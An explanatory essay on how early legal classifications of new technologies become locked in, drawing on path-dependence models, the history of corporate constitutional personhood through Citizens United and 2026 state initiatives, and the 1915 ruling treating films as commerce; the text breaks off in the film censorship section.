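# How early legal classifications of new technologies become locked in

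## What it means to classify a technology, and why a first answer can persist

A legal classification is a decision by a court, legislature or agency that a new thing belongs to a legal category, existing or new, and is subject to that category's rules. New technologies often require such decisions because most legal rules apply to categories (goods, publishers, authors, speech) whose drafters had older things in mind. The choice of category can settle a case before anyone looks closely at the facts. Suppose a user is injured by following a chatbot's advice. If the chatbot is a product, product liability law makes its maker answer for harm caused by a defect, often without proof of carelessness. If the chatbot's words are speech, the free-speech guarantee in the First Amendment to the US Constitution may defeat the same claim.

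When a court chooses between those labels, as American courts have begun to do, later judges cite the ruling, and companies and legislators plan around it. Economists call this path dependence, which the economic historian Douglas Puffert defines as the dependence of outcomes on the path of earlier outcomes and not simply on current conditions. His leading example is the width of railway track. The British engineer George Stephenson built early railways 4 feet 8½ inches wide because he had worked with that width on coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have mostly preferred broader track, yet over half of the world's routes use Stephenson's width because a new line gains most by matching its neighbours. Lock-in is the extreme case of path dependence. A classification is locked in when it stays in force because changing it has become costly or procedurally difficult, whether or not anyone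 still thinks it right.

### A model of early advantage

The simplest mathematical model of path dependence is the Pólya urn. An urn holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour and repeats. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. After three reds in a row, there are four red balls and one black, and the chance is 4/5. Early draws change the share of red far more than late ones. The first draw moved it from 1/2 to 2/3, while the hundredth, made with 101 balls in the urn, moves it by less than one percentage point.

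This is still some way from lock-in. The chance that the first n draws are all red is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1), which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so black is almost certain to be drawn eventually. Every number of reds in n draws, from none to n, is equally likely. The share of red settles in the long run, but it may settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither colour takes over.

For one colour to take over, the feedback has to be stronger than proportional. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) reviews a general model in which the chance of adding a colour can be any function of its current share. The economist W. Brian Arthur and two mathematicians reached the same model independently in 1983. In *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987) explain that such systems typically have several possible end states,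 and that early random events select among them. Franchini and Balzan (2022), in *Large Deviations Theory of Increasing Returns*, restate Arthur's market example, in which each new customer asks an odd number of earlier customers what they bought and copies the majority. One product almost surely ends with the whole market, because the leader's chance of winning the next customer is larger than its market share, so its lead tends to grow. If red has two-thirds of a large market and each newcomer asks three people, the chance that at least two of them bought red is 20/27, or 74%. At a four-fifths share, it is 90%.

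Arthur's best-known model, from 1989, adds buyers with different tastes. In the version Puffert sets out, some buyers prefer technique A and others technique B, but all of them value a technique more as others adopt it. Once A leads by more than twenty adopters, even buyers who prefer B choose A.

Courts behave more like those customers than like the classic urn. A judge who finds five rulings one way and one the other does not follow the minority one time in six, as a draw from the urn would predict. When a higher court has already ruled on the point, the trial courts below it must follow that ruling.

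### Three kinds of path dependence in law

In *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001), Oona Hathaway separates three strands of path dependence theory and finds all of them in the common law, which judges build case by case. Most later legal writing on the subject starts from this article.

In increasing returns path dependence, each decision raises the probability that the next will take a particular form. For example, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has policed privacy largely through individual enforcement cases. *Privacy Enforcement and Path Dependence* argues that this case-by-case growth closes off policy options. Even a new remedy, such as making a firm destroy algorithms it built from wrongly obtained data, can preserve the old theory of what counts as harm.

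Evolutionary path dependence is an idea from biology, in which long stable periods end in bursts of change that have to work with inherited material. The history of product liability fits this pattern. Nineteenth-century courts generally held that a manufacturer owed a duty only to the person who bought from it directly. New York's highest court made an exception in 1852 for a mislabelled poison, and courts later extended it to other dangerous things. In 1916 Judge Benjamin Cardozo enlarged this existing category to hold Buick liable for a car wheel that collapsed, and courts across the country soon abandoned the old rule.

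Sequencing path dependence means that the outcome depends on the order in which questions arrive. Imagine three judges who must label a new thing. From most to least preferred, the first ranks the labels product, service, speech; the second service, speech, product; the third speech, product, service. If the first case is between product and service, product wins two to one, then loses to speech in a later case. If the first case is instead between service and speech, service wins, then loses to product. The final label differs even though the judges' opinions are the same, provided the court does not reopen what it has already rejected. Litigants know that order matters. Lawyers for the NAACP, the American civil-rights organisation, attacked segregated law schools in cases decided in 1938 and 1950 before they won against segregated public schools in 1954.

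A classification is also harder to change the more other parts of the law depend on it. Bell (2013), in *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, calls this dependence embeddedness, and puts particular weight on cases where the organisation of the legal system underpins a rule. For example, *Procedural Path Dependence* explains that France enforces its ban on job discrimination mainly through criminal proceedings, because French criminal procedure can bring out the facts a claimant needs and civil procedure cannot. Treating discrimination chiefly as a civil wrong would therefore mean changing the rules of civil evidence as well.

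### What holds a classification in place

The most obvious mechanism is stare decisis, the practice by which courts follow earlier decisions. It applies to the holding, the part of a ruling needed to decide the case, and not to dicta, remarks the judge could have left out. Precedent makes the law predictable and restrains eccentric judges, but *The Path Dependence of the Law* points out that a judge who sees nothing new in a case has little need to justify the result, and so may not notice that conditions have changed.

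This perhaps ties later law to the first ruling less strongly than one would think. *Stare Decisis* (Fernandez and Ponzetto, 2010) models judges who can always depart from precedent but must write an opinion arguing that they have not, which takes more effort the bigger the change. Suppose the rule is a point on a scale, such as the level of risk above which an injurer must pay, and a judge inherits the point A₀ but would prefer Â. If the judge's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the rule's distance from Â, and the effort grows with the square of the change, the judge does best to choose (Â + cA₀)/(1 + c), where c measures how hard it is to depart from precedent. With c = 3, each judge moves the rule a quarter of the way towards the judge's own preference. After ten such judges, only about 6% of the first ruling's influence remains. On the model's assumptions, the biases of different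 judges tend to cancel, so the law drifts towards the efficient rule.

That is a serious argument against pessimism about precedent, and it seems broadly right for rules that can be adjusted by degrees. But many classifications are all-or-nothing. The First Amendment either covers something or does not, so a judge cannot change the answer gradually. The nearest substitute is an exception, which leaves the classification in place.

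Reliance and investment make a precedent harder to overturn. Once people have signed contracts and built businesses on a classification, changing it imposes losses on them, and courts take those losses into account. The Congressional Research Service lists reliance among the factors the Supreme Court considers before overruling itself, and divides it into economic, societal and governmental reliance. Reliance grows with time, whether the ruling was good or bad. Sourgens (2016), in *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law*, defends path dependence on the whole but acknowledges that reliance is a poor justification if the pattern people relied on was itself objectionable.

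Some of those who rely on a classification also organise to keep it. The firms that gain from a favourable category know who they are and can pay for lawyers and lobbyists, while the people who would gain from a change are often scattered or not yet customers. The record of US legislation partly supports this. *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (Christiansen and Eskridge, 2014) found very few corrective statutes that helped the poor or prisoners, and a vast number that dealt with the interests of businesses, state governments, women and other better-represented groups. But a business that loses from a classification can also lobby to undo it.

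Analogy extends a technology's first label to questions that nobody had asked when a court chose it. If the technology is treated as a kind of newspaper for one purpose, lawyers will argue that it is a newspaper for the next. Fernandez and Ponzetto show that analogies across areas of law make all the linked rules more stable but can introduce a lasting bias, because each rule becomes a compromise between what suits its own area and what suits the other. A first label also affects what people pay attention to. Frederick Schauer argues in *The Path-Dependence of Legal Positivism* that early concentration on one facet of an idea makes the other facets harder to recall and use, even though they remain logically possible. He is writing about legal theory, but his observation also applies to technology.

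The newest mechanism of lock-in is technical. Rebecca Crootof's *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (2019) considers courts that share their work with AI, such as a planned Estonian system for contract claims of up to €7,000, with appeal to a human judge. Engineers must translate legal rules into algorithms to build such a system. Crootof argues that this gives the rules a new kind of permanence, beyond the common law's existing conservatism, which she calls technological-legal lock-in. She writes about adjudication, but the same thing could plausibly happen wherever software applies a legal category thousands of times a day. Changing the law would then also mean finding and rewriting the code.

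### Reversal routes, from easiest to hardest

A reversal route is the body and procedure that can undo a classification. The available routes depend mostly on whether the classification is in an agency's rule, an interpretation of a statute, a treaty or the Constitution.

An agency can usually replace its own rule without an act of Congress, by publishing a proposal, taking comments and giving reasons. Opponents can sue, and their chances have been better since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of statutes.

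If the Supreme Court reads an ordinary statute in a way Congress dislikes, Congress can amend it. Christiansen and Eskridge counted 286 overrides of 275 decisions between 1967 and 2011, using a broad definition that includes both statutes that reject a ruling outright and statutes that only change how later cases would come out. The median delay was 4.6 years, but the mean was 11.4 because a few of the cases were very old, including one decided in 1806 and overridden in 2005. These delays cover only the rulings that Congress did override. Law & Liberty's *Constitutional Overrides?* puts the usual share of statutory rulings overridden at under 10%, perhaps much lower.

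Congressional overrides of the Court have also become less common. Christiansen and Eskridge counted 104 in the 1990s and 28 in the 2000s, with the sharp fall coming after 1998. They attributed much of the decline to security and economic crises, which displaced the revision of older statutes, and they expected a recovery. The Intercept (2020) still described overriding as a neglected tool. Two of Christiansen and Eskridge's findings matter for technology in particular. Telecommunications was among the fields with surprisingly few overrides, and Congress was more likely to act where the Court had divided closely, rejected a federal agency's view, or invited a correction.

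The Supreme Court can also overrule itself. According to Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?*, 236 of the Court's 29,202 rulings through its 2024 term (under 1%) overturned an earlier one. In the latest twenty terms, 21 of 1,471 did (1.4%). Overturned decisions had stood for 29 years on average, and for 38 years in the recent period. Ten had lasted a century or more. First Amendment cases make up 2.8% of all rulings but 6.4% of those that overturned a precedent, so speech law is somewhat less settled than average. The Congressional Research Service notes that it is difficult to predict when the Court will overturn a precedent, because the Court has never given a full list of the factors it weighs or said how it weighs them.

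The Supreme Court is more reluctant to overturn its rulings on statutes than its rulings on the Constitution. Justice Louis Brandeis gave the classic reason in a 1932 dissent, which the National Constitution Center's *A short list of overturned Supreme Court landmark decisions* reprints in part. He wrote that in most matters it is more important that a rule "be settled than that it be settled right", but that the Court has often corrected itself where only a constitutional amendment could otherwise correct it. The stricter rule for statutes therefore assumes that Congress will act to correct the Court. Christiansen and Eskridge likewise say that stare decisis for statutory rulings depends on a working process for overriding them, and that Congress has been using that process less and less.

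Treaties are even harder to change, because a country needs the agreement of others to alter its obligations. Any revision of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, requires a unanimous vote of the members voting, and the last revision was in 1971. A country can leave a treaty, but it then loses the other benefits of membership.

Amending the US Constitution is the hardest way to reverse a court ruling, because it normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Christiansen and Eskridge name four Supreme Court rulings that amendments undid, the last in 1971. They concerned lawsuits against states, the citizenship of Black Americans, the federal income tax and the voting age in state elections. Some lists add one or two more, such as an 1875 ruling on women's suffrage. A statute cannot change what the Constitution covers,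 but Congress can sometimes pass a new one that reaches its goal in a way the Court will allow. By a count reported in Law & Liberty, Congress overrode 12 of the 41 rulings in which the Court under Chief Justice William Rehnquist had struck down federal law.

### Baseball's exemption

A legal classification may go unrevised even when there is a way to revise it. In 1922 the Supreme Court considered whether professional baseball fell under the Sherman Act, the federal statute against monopolies, which reaches only interstate commerce. The Court held unanimously that staging baseball games was a local affair and that the players' travel between states was incidental. Within two decades the Court had broadened its view of interstate commerce so much that this reasoning no longer held.

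The question returned to the Court in 1953, when a minor-league player named George Toolson challenged the reserve clause, the contract term that tied a player to his club. In a one-paragraph opinion, the Court declined to re-examine the 1922 ruling. The majority said that baseball had developed for thirty years on the understanding that the antitrust laws did not apply, and that if they ought to apply, Congress should say so. The Court then refused to extend the exemption to boxing in 1955 and to football in 1957, by which time baseball's classification rested only on its history and no longer on the original reasons for it.

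In 1972 the Supreme Court considered another challenge, brought by Curt Flood, an outfielder whom the St. Louis Cardinals had traded against his will. The Court conceded that baseball was a business engaged in interstate commerce and called its antitrust exemption "an exception and an anomaly", but kept it by five votes to three. Justice William Douglas, who had joined the majority in 1953, wrote in dissent that he had lived to regret it. Congress did not act until 1998, when it applied the antitrust laws to the employment of major-league players and left the rest of the exemption in place.

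Most of the mechanisms appear in this case. The owners had invested in reliance on the ruling and lobbied to keep it. The Court waited for Congress to act, then treated decades of congressional inaction as a reason to keep the ruling. Analogy is the exception, because the Court refused to extend the label to other sports. That probably helped the exemption survive, since an oddity confined to one sport does limited harm.

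### Persistence and error

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have been the most persistent critics of arguments of this kind. They argue that survival alone does not show that a choice was good or bad. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis 1998) distinguishes three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this at the time, and switching now is not worth it. In the third, people knew of a better arrangement and could have adopted it, but failed to do so. They say the first two are common, but they found no proven case of the third in private markets.

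Liebowitz and Margolis argue from one of Arthur's own examples, in which technique A gives its user a return of 10 at the start and 20 after a hundred adoptions, while technique B gives 4 at the start and 34 after a hundred. The first adopter chooses A, so does everyone after, and all end up with less than they could have had. Liebowitz and Margolis answer that real people would foresee this. The owner of B could pay early users to join, recover the money later and grow rich. Their research on the QWERTY keyboard, the standard example of an inferior design that survived, found that much of the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout traced back to August Dvorak himself.

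The objection applies to law, but with less force. Liebowitz and Margolis concede that legal change has no complete equivalent of the entrepreneur who profits by selling a better rule, and that they are "less sanguine" about law that evolves from law. But they also cite evidence that when American states wrote statutes for limited liability companies, the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one. Legislatures that can watch one another's experiments may escape a poor start more easily than courts can. Hathaway proposes that courts consider relaxing stare decisis where they expect path dependence to be especially harmful. A critic of an old classification therefore needs to identify a better category that was available and explain why nobody adopted it, not just show that the classification is old and the reasons for it have gone.

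The economists' reassurance is weakest in its reliance on foresight. Puffert replies that people choosing among untried techniques usually cannot tell which will prove worthwhile, so they may commit to the wrong one before they find out. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, control is easy, but nobody knows enough about the technology's effects to say what to control. By the time the effects are plain, the economy depends on the technology so heavily that control has become slow and expensive. Crootof cites the legal scholar Gaia Bernstein for a related claim, that changing a technology's design becomes less likely as time passes.

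Collingridge's dilemma is awkward for courts because they can't wait for evidence as a legislature can. A judge with an injured plaintiff and a motion to dismiss has to rule, and the early cases arrive when the least is known about the technology. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. A court can follow this advice by deciding on the narrowest ground available, and by ruling on a statute before turning to the Constitution. A legislature can follow it by putting an expiry date on a new category.

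## Corporations as constitutional persons, from 1886

A corporation lets many people own a business as a single unit, which can hold property and go to court under its own name. Corporations are an old idea, but they were rare in the early United States because each one needed its own charter from a legislature. From the middle of the nineteenth century most states let people form one by filing papers, and by the 1880s railroad corporations were the largest businesses in the country. Courts then had to decide whether the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868 after the abolition of slavery, protected corporations. The amendment forbids a state to deprive "any person" of life, liberty or property without due process of law, or to deny "any person" the equal protection of the laws. The Supreme Court classified corporations as persons under the amendment in 1886 and has never reversed that classification.

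A legal person is any entity, human or not, that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. Well before the Fourteenth Amendment, state courts had usually read "person" in ordinary statutes to include corporations, and in 1871 Congress provided that the word in federal statutes "may extend" to them. There were exceptions, such as an 1874 Ohio decision that limited "person" in a criminal statute to humans. No one had settled whether the word included corporations in the amendment's guarantee, which was written mainly to protect freed slaves.

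### The railroad tax cases

Under California's constitution of 1879, a landowner with a mortgage paid property tax on the value of the land minus the debt, but a large railroad paid on the full value. The Southern Pacific Railroad, which had borrowed heavily, refused to pay and argued that the state was denying it equal protection. In 1882, Supreme Court Justice Stephen Field, sitting in the lower federal court in California, agreed in a suit over San Mateo County's taxes. He reasoned that courts should look past the corporation's name to the people who composed it, and protect their property.

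When the case reached the Supreme Court in December 1882, Roscoe Conkling represented the railroad. He was a former senator who had sat on the congressional committee that drafted the amendment. *We the Corporations* (Winkler, 2018) describes how Conkling presented an unpublished journal of the committee's meetings. He told the justices that an early draft had protected "citizens", and that the committee had switched to "person" to include corporations. In fact, the committee never made that change, and its members had no plan to protect business. According to a review of Winkler's book from Boston University, Conkling's fellow lawyers discovered the falsehood, and he did not appear for the railroad in its later cases.

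Some historians of the 1920s believed Conkling and concluded that the drafters had secretly written the amendment for business. Howard Jay Graham, who studied the journal in the 1930s, rejected that theory, and later historians have generally agreed with him. But the title of Winkler's 2018 magazine article, *‘Corporations Are People’ Is Built on an Incredible 19th-Century Lie*, probably overstates what the deception achieved. The Court never ruled on the San Mateo case, and Field had reached the result the railroad wanted, on other grounds, before Conkling spoke.

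The second case was over about $13,400 in unpaid state and county tax in Santa Clara County. Field again ruled for the railroad on constitutional grounds, and the Supreme Court heard the appeal in January 1886. Before the argument began, Chief Justice Morrison Waite told the lawyers that the Court did not want to hear argument on whether the equal protection clause applied to these corporations, and added, "We are all of opinion that it does."

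The Court did not answer that question in its May decision. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote for a unanimous Court that California law let the state tax board assess a railroad's track and rolling stock, but left the fences along the line to county officials. The board had included the fences in a single total. Since nobody could separate their value from the rest, the whole assessment was void under state law, and the Court did not need to consider the Constitution.

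Waite's remark survived because of J. C. Bancroft Davis, the official who prepared the U.S. Supreme Court's decisions for publication. Davis wrote to Waite to check his note of the remark. Waite replied that the note was accurate enough and, because the Court had avoided the constitutional question, left Davis to decide whether to print it. Davis printed it and also wrote a headnote, the summary that precedes an opinion. The published report of *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific R. Co.* therefore opens with the statement that the "defendant Corporations are persons" within the meaning of the clause. A headnote has no legal force, as the Court confirmed in 1906. The remark itself carried less legal weight than an ordinary dictum because it was not part of the opinion.

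### From remark to settled law

The remark became a precedent in about three years. In *Pembina Consolidated Silver Mining Co. v. Pennsylvania*, 125 U.S. 181 (1888), Field wrote for the Court that there was "no doubt" that the word "person" included a private corporation, because a corporation is merely an association of individuals. In *Minneapolis & St. Louis Railway Co. v. Beckwith*, 129 U.S. 26 (1889), he wrote that the Court had "so held" in *Santa Clara*, and cited *Pembina* as repeating the doctrine. In *Covington & Lexington Turnpike Road Co. v. Sandford*, 164 U.S. 578 (1896), Harlan, who had carefully avoided the point ten years earlier, described it as settled for both equal protection and due process.

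The corporations lost in both *Pembina* and *Beckwith*. The first upheld a licence fee on an out-of-state mining company's office, and the second upheld double damages against a railroad that had killed livestock and failed to pay for it in time. These losses probably made the classification easier to accept, since a state that had just won had little reason to complain about how the Court described its opponent. The classification later affected results. In *Gulf, Colorado & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. Ellis*, 165 U.S. 150 (1897), the Court relied on equal protection to strike down a Texas law that made railroads, but not other defendants, pay the lawyers' fees of people who won small claims against them.

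In a 1912 book, Charles Wallace Collins, a lawyer from Alabama, counted 604 Supreme Court cases under the Fourteenth Amendment since 1868. Corporations were involved in 312 of them (52%), and only 28 (under 5%) concerned the rights of Black Americans. Winkler, a law professor, gives the same two figures.

In 1913 Charles Warren, a historian of the Court, examined some 560 due process and equal protection decisions from 1887 to 1911 and found that the Court had struck down a state law in fewer than forty. His finding casts doubt on the claim in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Long March of the Corporate Rights Movement* that corporations won most of their cases. A business also didn't have to be a corporation to use the amendment. Joseph Lochner, who in 1905 won the best-known of these cases, against a limit on bakers' hours, was an individual bakery owner. Collins's count covers who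 brought constitutional claims, so it can't show how many state laws would have survived if corporations had not been persons.

Two justices later asked the Court to stop treating corporations as persons under the Fourteenth Amendment. In *Connecticut General Life Insurance Co. v. Johnson*, 303 U.S. 77 (1938), the Court struck down a California tax on an out-of-state insurer, and Justice Hugo Black dissented alone. He argued that nobody had told the people who ratified the amendment that they were limiting the states' power over corporations. He also said that less than half of one per cent of early Fourteenth Amendment cases protected Black Americans, which is about a tenth of the share that Collins's numbers imply.

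Justice William Douglas, joined by Black, made the fuller case in *Wheeling Steel Corp. v. Glander*, 337 U.S. 562 (1949). He noted that the amendment's first section also refers to "persons born or naturalized" in the United States, who can only be human, and that the Court itself had held that the "liberty" it protects belongs to natural persons. Including corporations therefore requires changing the meaning of "person" from one clause to the next. Douglas also noted that the precedent had grown through cases in which the Court upheld a law against a corporation's equal protection claim, because the Court had assumed, without needing to decide, that the corporation was entitled to make the claim.

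Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote the majority opinion, added a separate note to explain why he had not addressed the point. Ohio had not raised it, the lower courts had not considered it, and the Court had ruled consistently on it since 1886. By then the classification was 63 years old, more than twice the average age of the precedents the Court has overturned. The dissents also came when the answer mattered less. After 1937 the Court largely stopped using the Fourteenth Amendment against economic regulation, so legislatures could regulate corporations even if corporations were persons.

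### Political spending

The classification became important again in free speech cases. Winkler explains that early in the twentieth century, the Court held that corporations had property rights but not personal liberty rights. The more liberal mid-century Courts abandoned this distinction, often in favor of sympathetic litigants. In 1936 the Court struck down a Louisiana tax aimed at large newspapers, whose publishers were corporations. In 1958 it allowed the NAACP, also a corporation, to withhold its members' names from Alabama.

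*First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti*, 435 U.S. 765 (1978), extended political speech rights to business corporations. Massachusetts had banned them from spending money on a referendum unless the question materially affected their business, and the bank wanted to oppose a graduated income tax. The Court struck down the ban five to four. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the lower court should have asked whether the law restricted speech that the First Amendment protects, not whether corporations have First Amendment rights. In a footnote, he cited *Santa Clara* and wrote that corporate personhood had been settled for almost a century.

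In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, 558 U.S. 310 (2010), a non-profit corporation wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton, then a presidential candidate. The Court, again five to four, struck down the federal ban on independent election spending by corporations and overruled a 1990 decision that had upheld a similar state law. It left in place the ban on corporate contributions to federal candidates. Justice Anthony Kennedy followed Powell's approach and argued that a speaker's corporate identity does not justify suppressing political speech.

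Since both opinions rest on the value of the speech, overruling *Santa Clara* would not by itself undo *Citizens United*. The First Amendment restricts Congress, and its free-speech clause does not contain the word "person". Personhood could still matter for state laws, because the free-speech guarantee binds the states through the Fourteenth Amendment's due process clause, which protects a "person". Winkler likewise thinks critics exaggerate the role of personhood. He notes that by 2016 sixteen states had endorsed a constitutional amendment to overturn *Citizens United* and confine constitutional rights to human beings; ratification would require 38 states.

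### A bundle of separate rights

Calling a corporation a person has never settled which rights it has. The courts have decided that right by right, as these examples show.

| Right or status | Do corporations have it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Equal protection, and due process for property | Yes | *Beckwith* (1889), *Covington* (1896) |
| Protection from unreasonable searches | Yes, though weaker than an individual's | *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) |
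| Privilege against self-incrimination | No | *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) |
| Citizenship for the purpose of suing in federal court | Yes | *Louisville Railroad Co. v. Letson* (1844), now a statute |
| Citizenship that entitles visitors from other states to equal treatment | No | *Paul v. Virginia* (1869) |
| Independent political spending | Yes | *Bellotti* (1978), *Citizens United* (2010) |
| "Personal privacy" under the Freedom of Information Act | No | *FCC v. AT&T* (2011) |

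*Hale v. Henkel* protected corporations against unreasonable searches but not against self-incrimination. A grand jury investigating the tobacco trade had ordered a company officer to hand over the company's papers. The Court ruled that the company could not refuse on the ground that the papers might incriminate it, because a state creates a corporation and gives it special privileges, and the government may ask whether it has abused them. But the Court also found the order an unreasonable search because it demanded far too many documents.

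AT&T's case was about a statute. The company had given documents to the Federal Communications Commission during an investigation, and a trade association of its competitors asked to see them. AT&T relied on an exemption for records whose release would invade "personal privacy", and argued that since the Act expressly defines "person" to include corporations, "personal" did too. The Court unanimously disagreed, because "personal" ordinarily refers to human beings and the definition of "person" did not carry over to the adjective.

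Rights can be separated in this way for any legal person, which is why *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (Forrest, 2024) treats corporations as a precedent for granting status by degrees.

The main defence of corporate rights is that they protect the people behind the firm. *The Derivative Nature of Corporate Constitutional Rights* (Blair and Pollman, 2015) shows that the Supreme Court has relied on this reasoning for two hundred years. If a state could seize a company's factory without compensation, the shareholders would bear the loss. If it could censor a newspaper because a corporation publishes it, press freedom would mean little. The NAACP's case is perhaps the best example, since Alabama wanted its membership list to identify the members, who could not object in their own names without revealing themselves.

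This defence has little to do with personhood. A corporation that is a separate person has its own rights and duties, distinct from those of its members. On the derivative view, a court looks past the corporation to the rights of its members, as Field did in the tax cases. Winkler finds that the Court has more often taken the derivative view when expanding corporate rights, and has traditionally used separate personhood to justify limiting them. So property rights might well be about the same today if the Court had answered differently in 1886, with claims made in the shareholders' names.

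The derivative argument is strongest where the members' interest is plain. It is weaker for political spending by a large public company, whose shareholders hold opposing political views and often own their shares through pension funds. They invested to make money, and the managers choose the message. Defenders answer that dissatisfied shareholders can sell or vote out the board, but this is harder for those who don't know about the spending or who own their shares through a fund.

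### Redefining corporate powers

Two states have recently tried to get around *Citizens United* without challenging corporate personhood. Their theory builds on an 1819 opinion in which Chief Justice John Marshall described a corporation as a creature of law with only the properties its charter confers. States usually keep the right to change those charters by general legislation. As the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Transparent Election Initiative* (2025) explains, a state can therefore revoke every power it has granted to its corporations and grant back only those needed for business, leaving out political spending. The state then applies the same limit to out-of-state corporations doing business there. Under this theory, a corporation that spends money on an election exceeds its powers, and the state has not restricted any right.

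Truthout's *Montana Has an Ambitious Plan to End Dark Money in Elections* traces the plan to a paper by Tom Moore, who had worked at the Federal Election Commission. In 2024 he sent a draft to Jeff Mangan, Montana's former campaign-finance regulator, who decided to try the plan there. Montana was a natural place to begin because its voters had banned corporate political spending in 1912, and the US Supreme Court struck that law down in 2012 based on *Citizens United*.

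Mangan's group first proposed an amendment to the state constitution. KPAX's *Montana Supreme Court rejects initiative on corporate political spending* reports that the justices unanimously rejected it, because a single amendment may make only one substantive change. The group then proposed an ordinary statute, Initiative 194, and the court dismissed an early challenge from business groups, according to News From The States. The legislature can amend or repeal a statute more easily than a constitutional amendment.

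Voters approved the initiative on 3 November 2026 with 65% of the vote. On the same day, several non-profit corporations and the Montana Republican Party sued in federal court to overturn it (Winger, 2026, *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*). The state's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, considers the measure an infringement of free speech and will not defend it (O'Neil, 2026, *Knudsen won’t defend I-194’s constitutionality*). By 20 November, the group behind the initiative had asked the court to let it defend the measure instead (O’Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*).

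Hawaii passed such a law first, through its legislature. Governor Josh Green signed Act 11 on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027 unless a court blocks it. Wing (2026), in *Act 11 lawsuit tracker*, a page run by a group that supports the law, follows two federal suits against it, one from a local think tank and the other from the US Chamber of Commerce. As of 13 November, Judge Leslie Kobayashi had not ruled on requests in both suits to suspend the law. Green has decided not to reappoint the attorney general who was defending it. Fukumoto (2026), in *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, urged state senators to ask Green's nominee, Matthew Dvonch, where he stands. Stewart (2026), in *Montana passes I-194 to limit corporate spending on elections*, reports that other states are watching.

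Opponents say the states have only changed the label. Reason's *Hawaii's end run around ‘Citizens United’ faces a First Amendment roadblock* (2026) describes Hawaii's law as reclassifying political speech as a "power" that the state can revoke. Existing precedent favours this objection. Justice William Rehnquist argued in his *Bellotti* dissent, which no other justice joined, that a state need not give business corporations the power to spend on politics. In *Citizens United* the majority wrote that a state cannot require corporations to give up First Amendment rights in exchange for the advantages of incorporation. Both new laws also exempt the news media, which makes them look more like rules about who may speak than neutral corporate law.

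Supporters reply that a state is not making corporations surrender anything if it never granted them the power. In Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United*, the law professor Daniel Greenwood says that a court determined to intervene could stretch some doctrine to do so, but he doubts that even the present justices would be comfortable holding that "the First Amendment constitutionalizes corporate law". The trial judges in Montana and Hawaii must follow *Citizens United*, so the new laws will probably fail in their courts. Only the Supreme Court could adopt the distinction on which the laws depend.

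## Films as commerce rather than speech, 1915 to 1952

In 1915 the US Supreme Court classified the showing of films as a business, not as speech or part of the press. States could therefore require distributors to get a censor's approval before the public saw a film, which no state required of newspapers. Unlike corporate personhood, this classification lasted only until 1952, when the Court abandoned it. The last state censorship board did not close until 1981.

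### The Ohio case

Theatres built for films began to open in the United States in 1902, and within a decade there were more than 20,000. In 1907 Chicago passed the first censorship ordinance, which let the chief of police refuse a permit for an obscene or immoral film. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the ordinance in 1909, partly because it thought audiences at five- and ten-cent theatres especially needed protection from bad influences. According to EBSCO's *Film Censorship*, Pennsylvania passed the first state law in 1911, and Ohio and Kansas followed in 1913.

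Ohio's law required distributors to submit every film to a state board, which could approve only films "of a moral, educational or amusing and harmless character". Anyone who showed an unapproved film faced a penalty. The board charged a dollar for each reel of up to 1,000 feet, and the same again for every copy.

The Mutual Film Corporation, which supplied seven or eight thousand theatres, sued to stop the law. Hwang explains in *From Spectacle to Speech* that the company worried less about bans than about delay. It tried to release each film everywhere on the same day, which was hard if every state reviewed films separately. Its lawyers argued that the law burdened interstate commerce, gave the censors no real standard to apply, and violated freedom of speech.

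Mutual based its speech argument on Ohio's constitution, because the First Amendment then restricted only the federal government. That constitution guaranteed that every citizen could speak, write and publish freely, "being responsible for the abuse of the right". Mutual read this to mean that the state could punish a harmful film after it was shown but could not require permission in advance.

The Court unanimously rejected every argument in *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915). Justice Joseph McKenna accepted that films could convey ideas, but said the same of the theatre, the circus and "all other shows and spectacles". He thought it was against common sense to give all of them the freedom of the press for that reason. States had long licensed theatres, and nobody in the earlier cases seemed to have thought that freedom of opinion was at stake. He concluded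 that showing films was "a business pure and simple", conducted for profit, and that Ohio's constitution did not treat it as part of the press.

The argument from profit is weak, since newspaper owners also publish for profit. McKenna's other reasons depended on his beliefs about film. He called films "mere representations" of events and ideas already known, as if film-makers added nothing to what they recorded. He also thought films unusually capable of doing harm, because they were so attractive and drew men, women and children together. These beliefs are hard to reconcile, since a medium with that much influence over its audience probably affects public opinion too. Mutual itself produced newsreels. *The Birth of a Nation*, which glorified the Ku Klux Klan, opened in the same month as the ruling, and several cities banned it, some for fear of riots.

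### Censorship boards and the production code

The ruling removed the main legal doubt about film censorship, which already existed. The Court upheld the Kansas law on the same day. Maryland set up a board in 1916, New York in 1921 and Virginia in 1922. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland (1965)* reports that seven states and dozens of municipalities had film censorship laws at some point.

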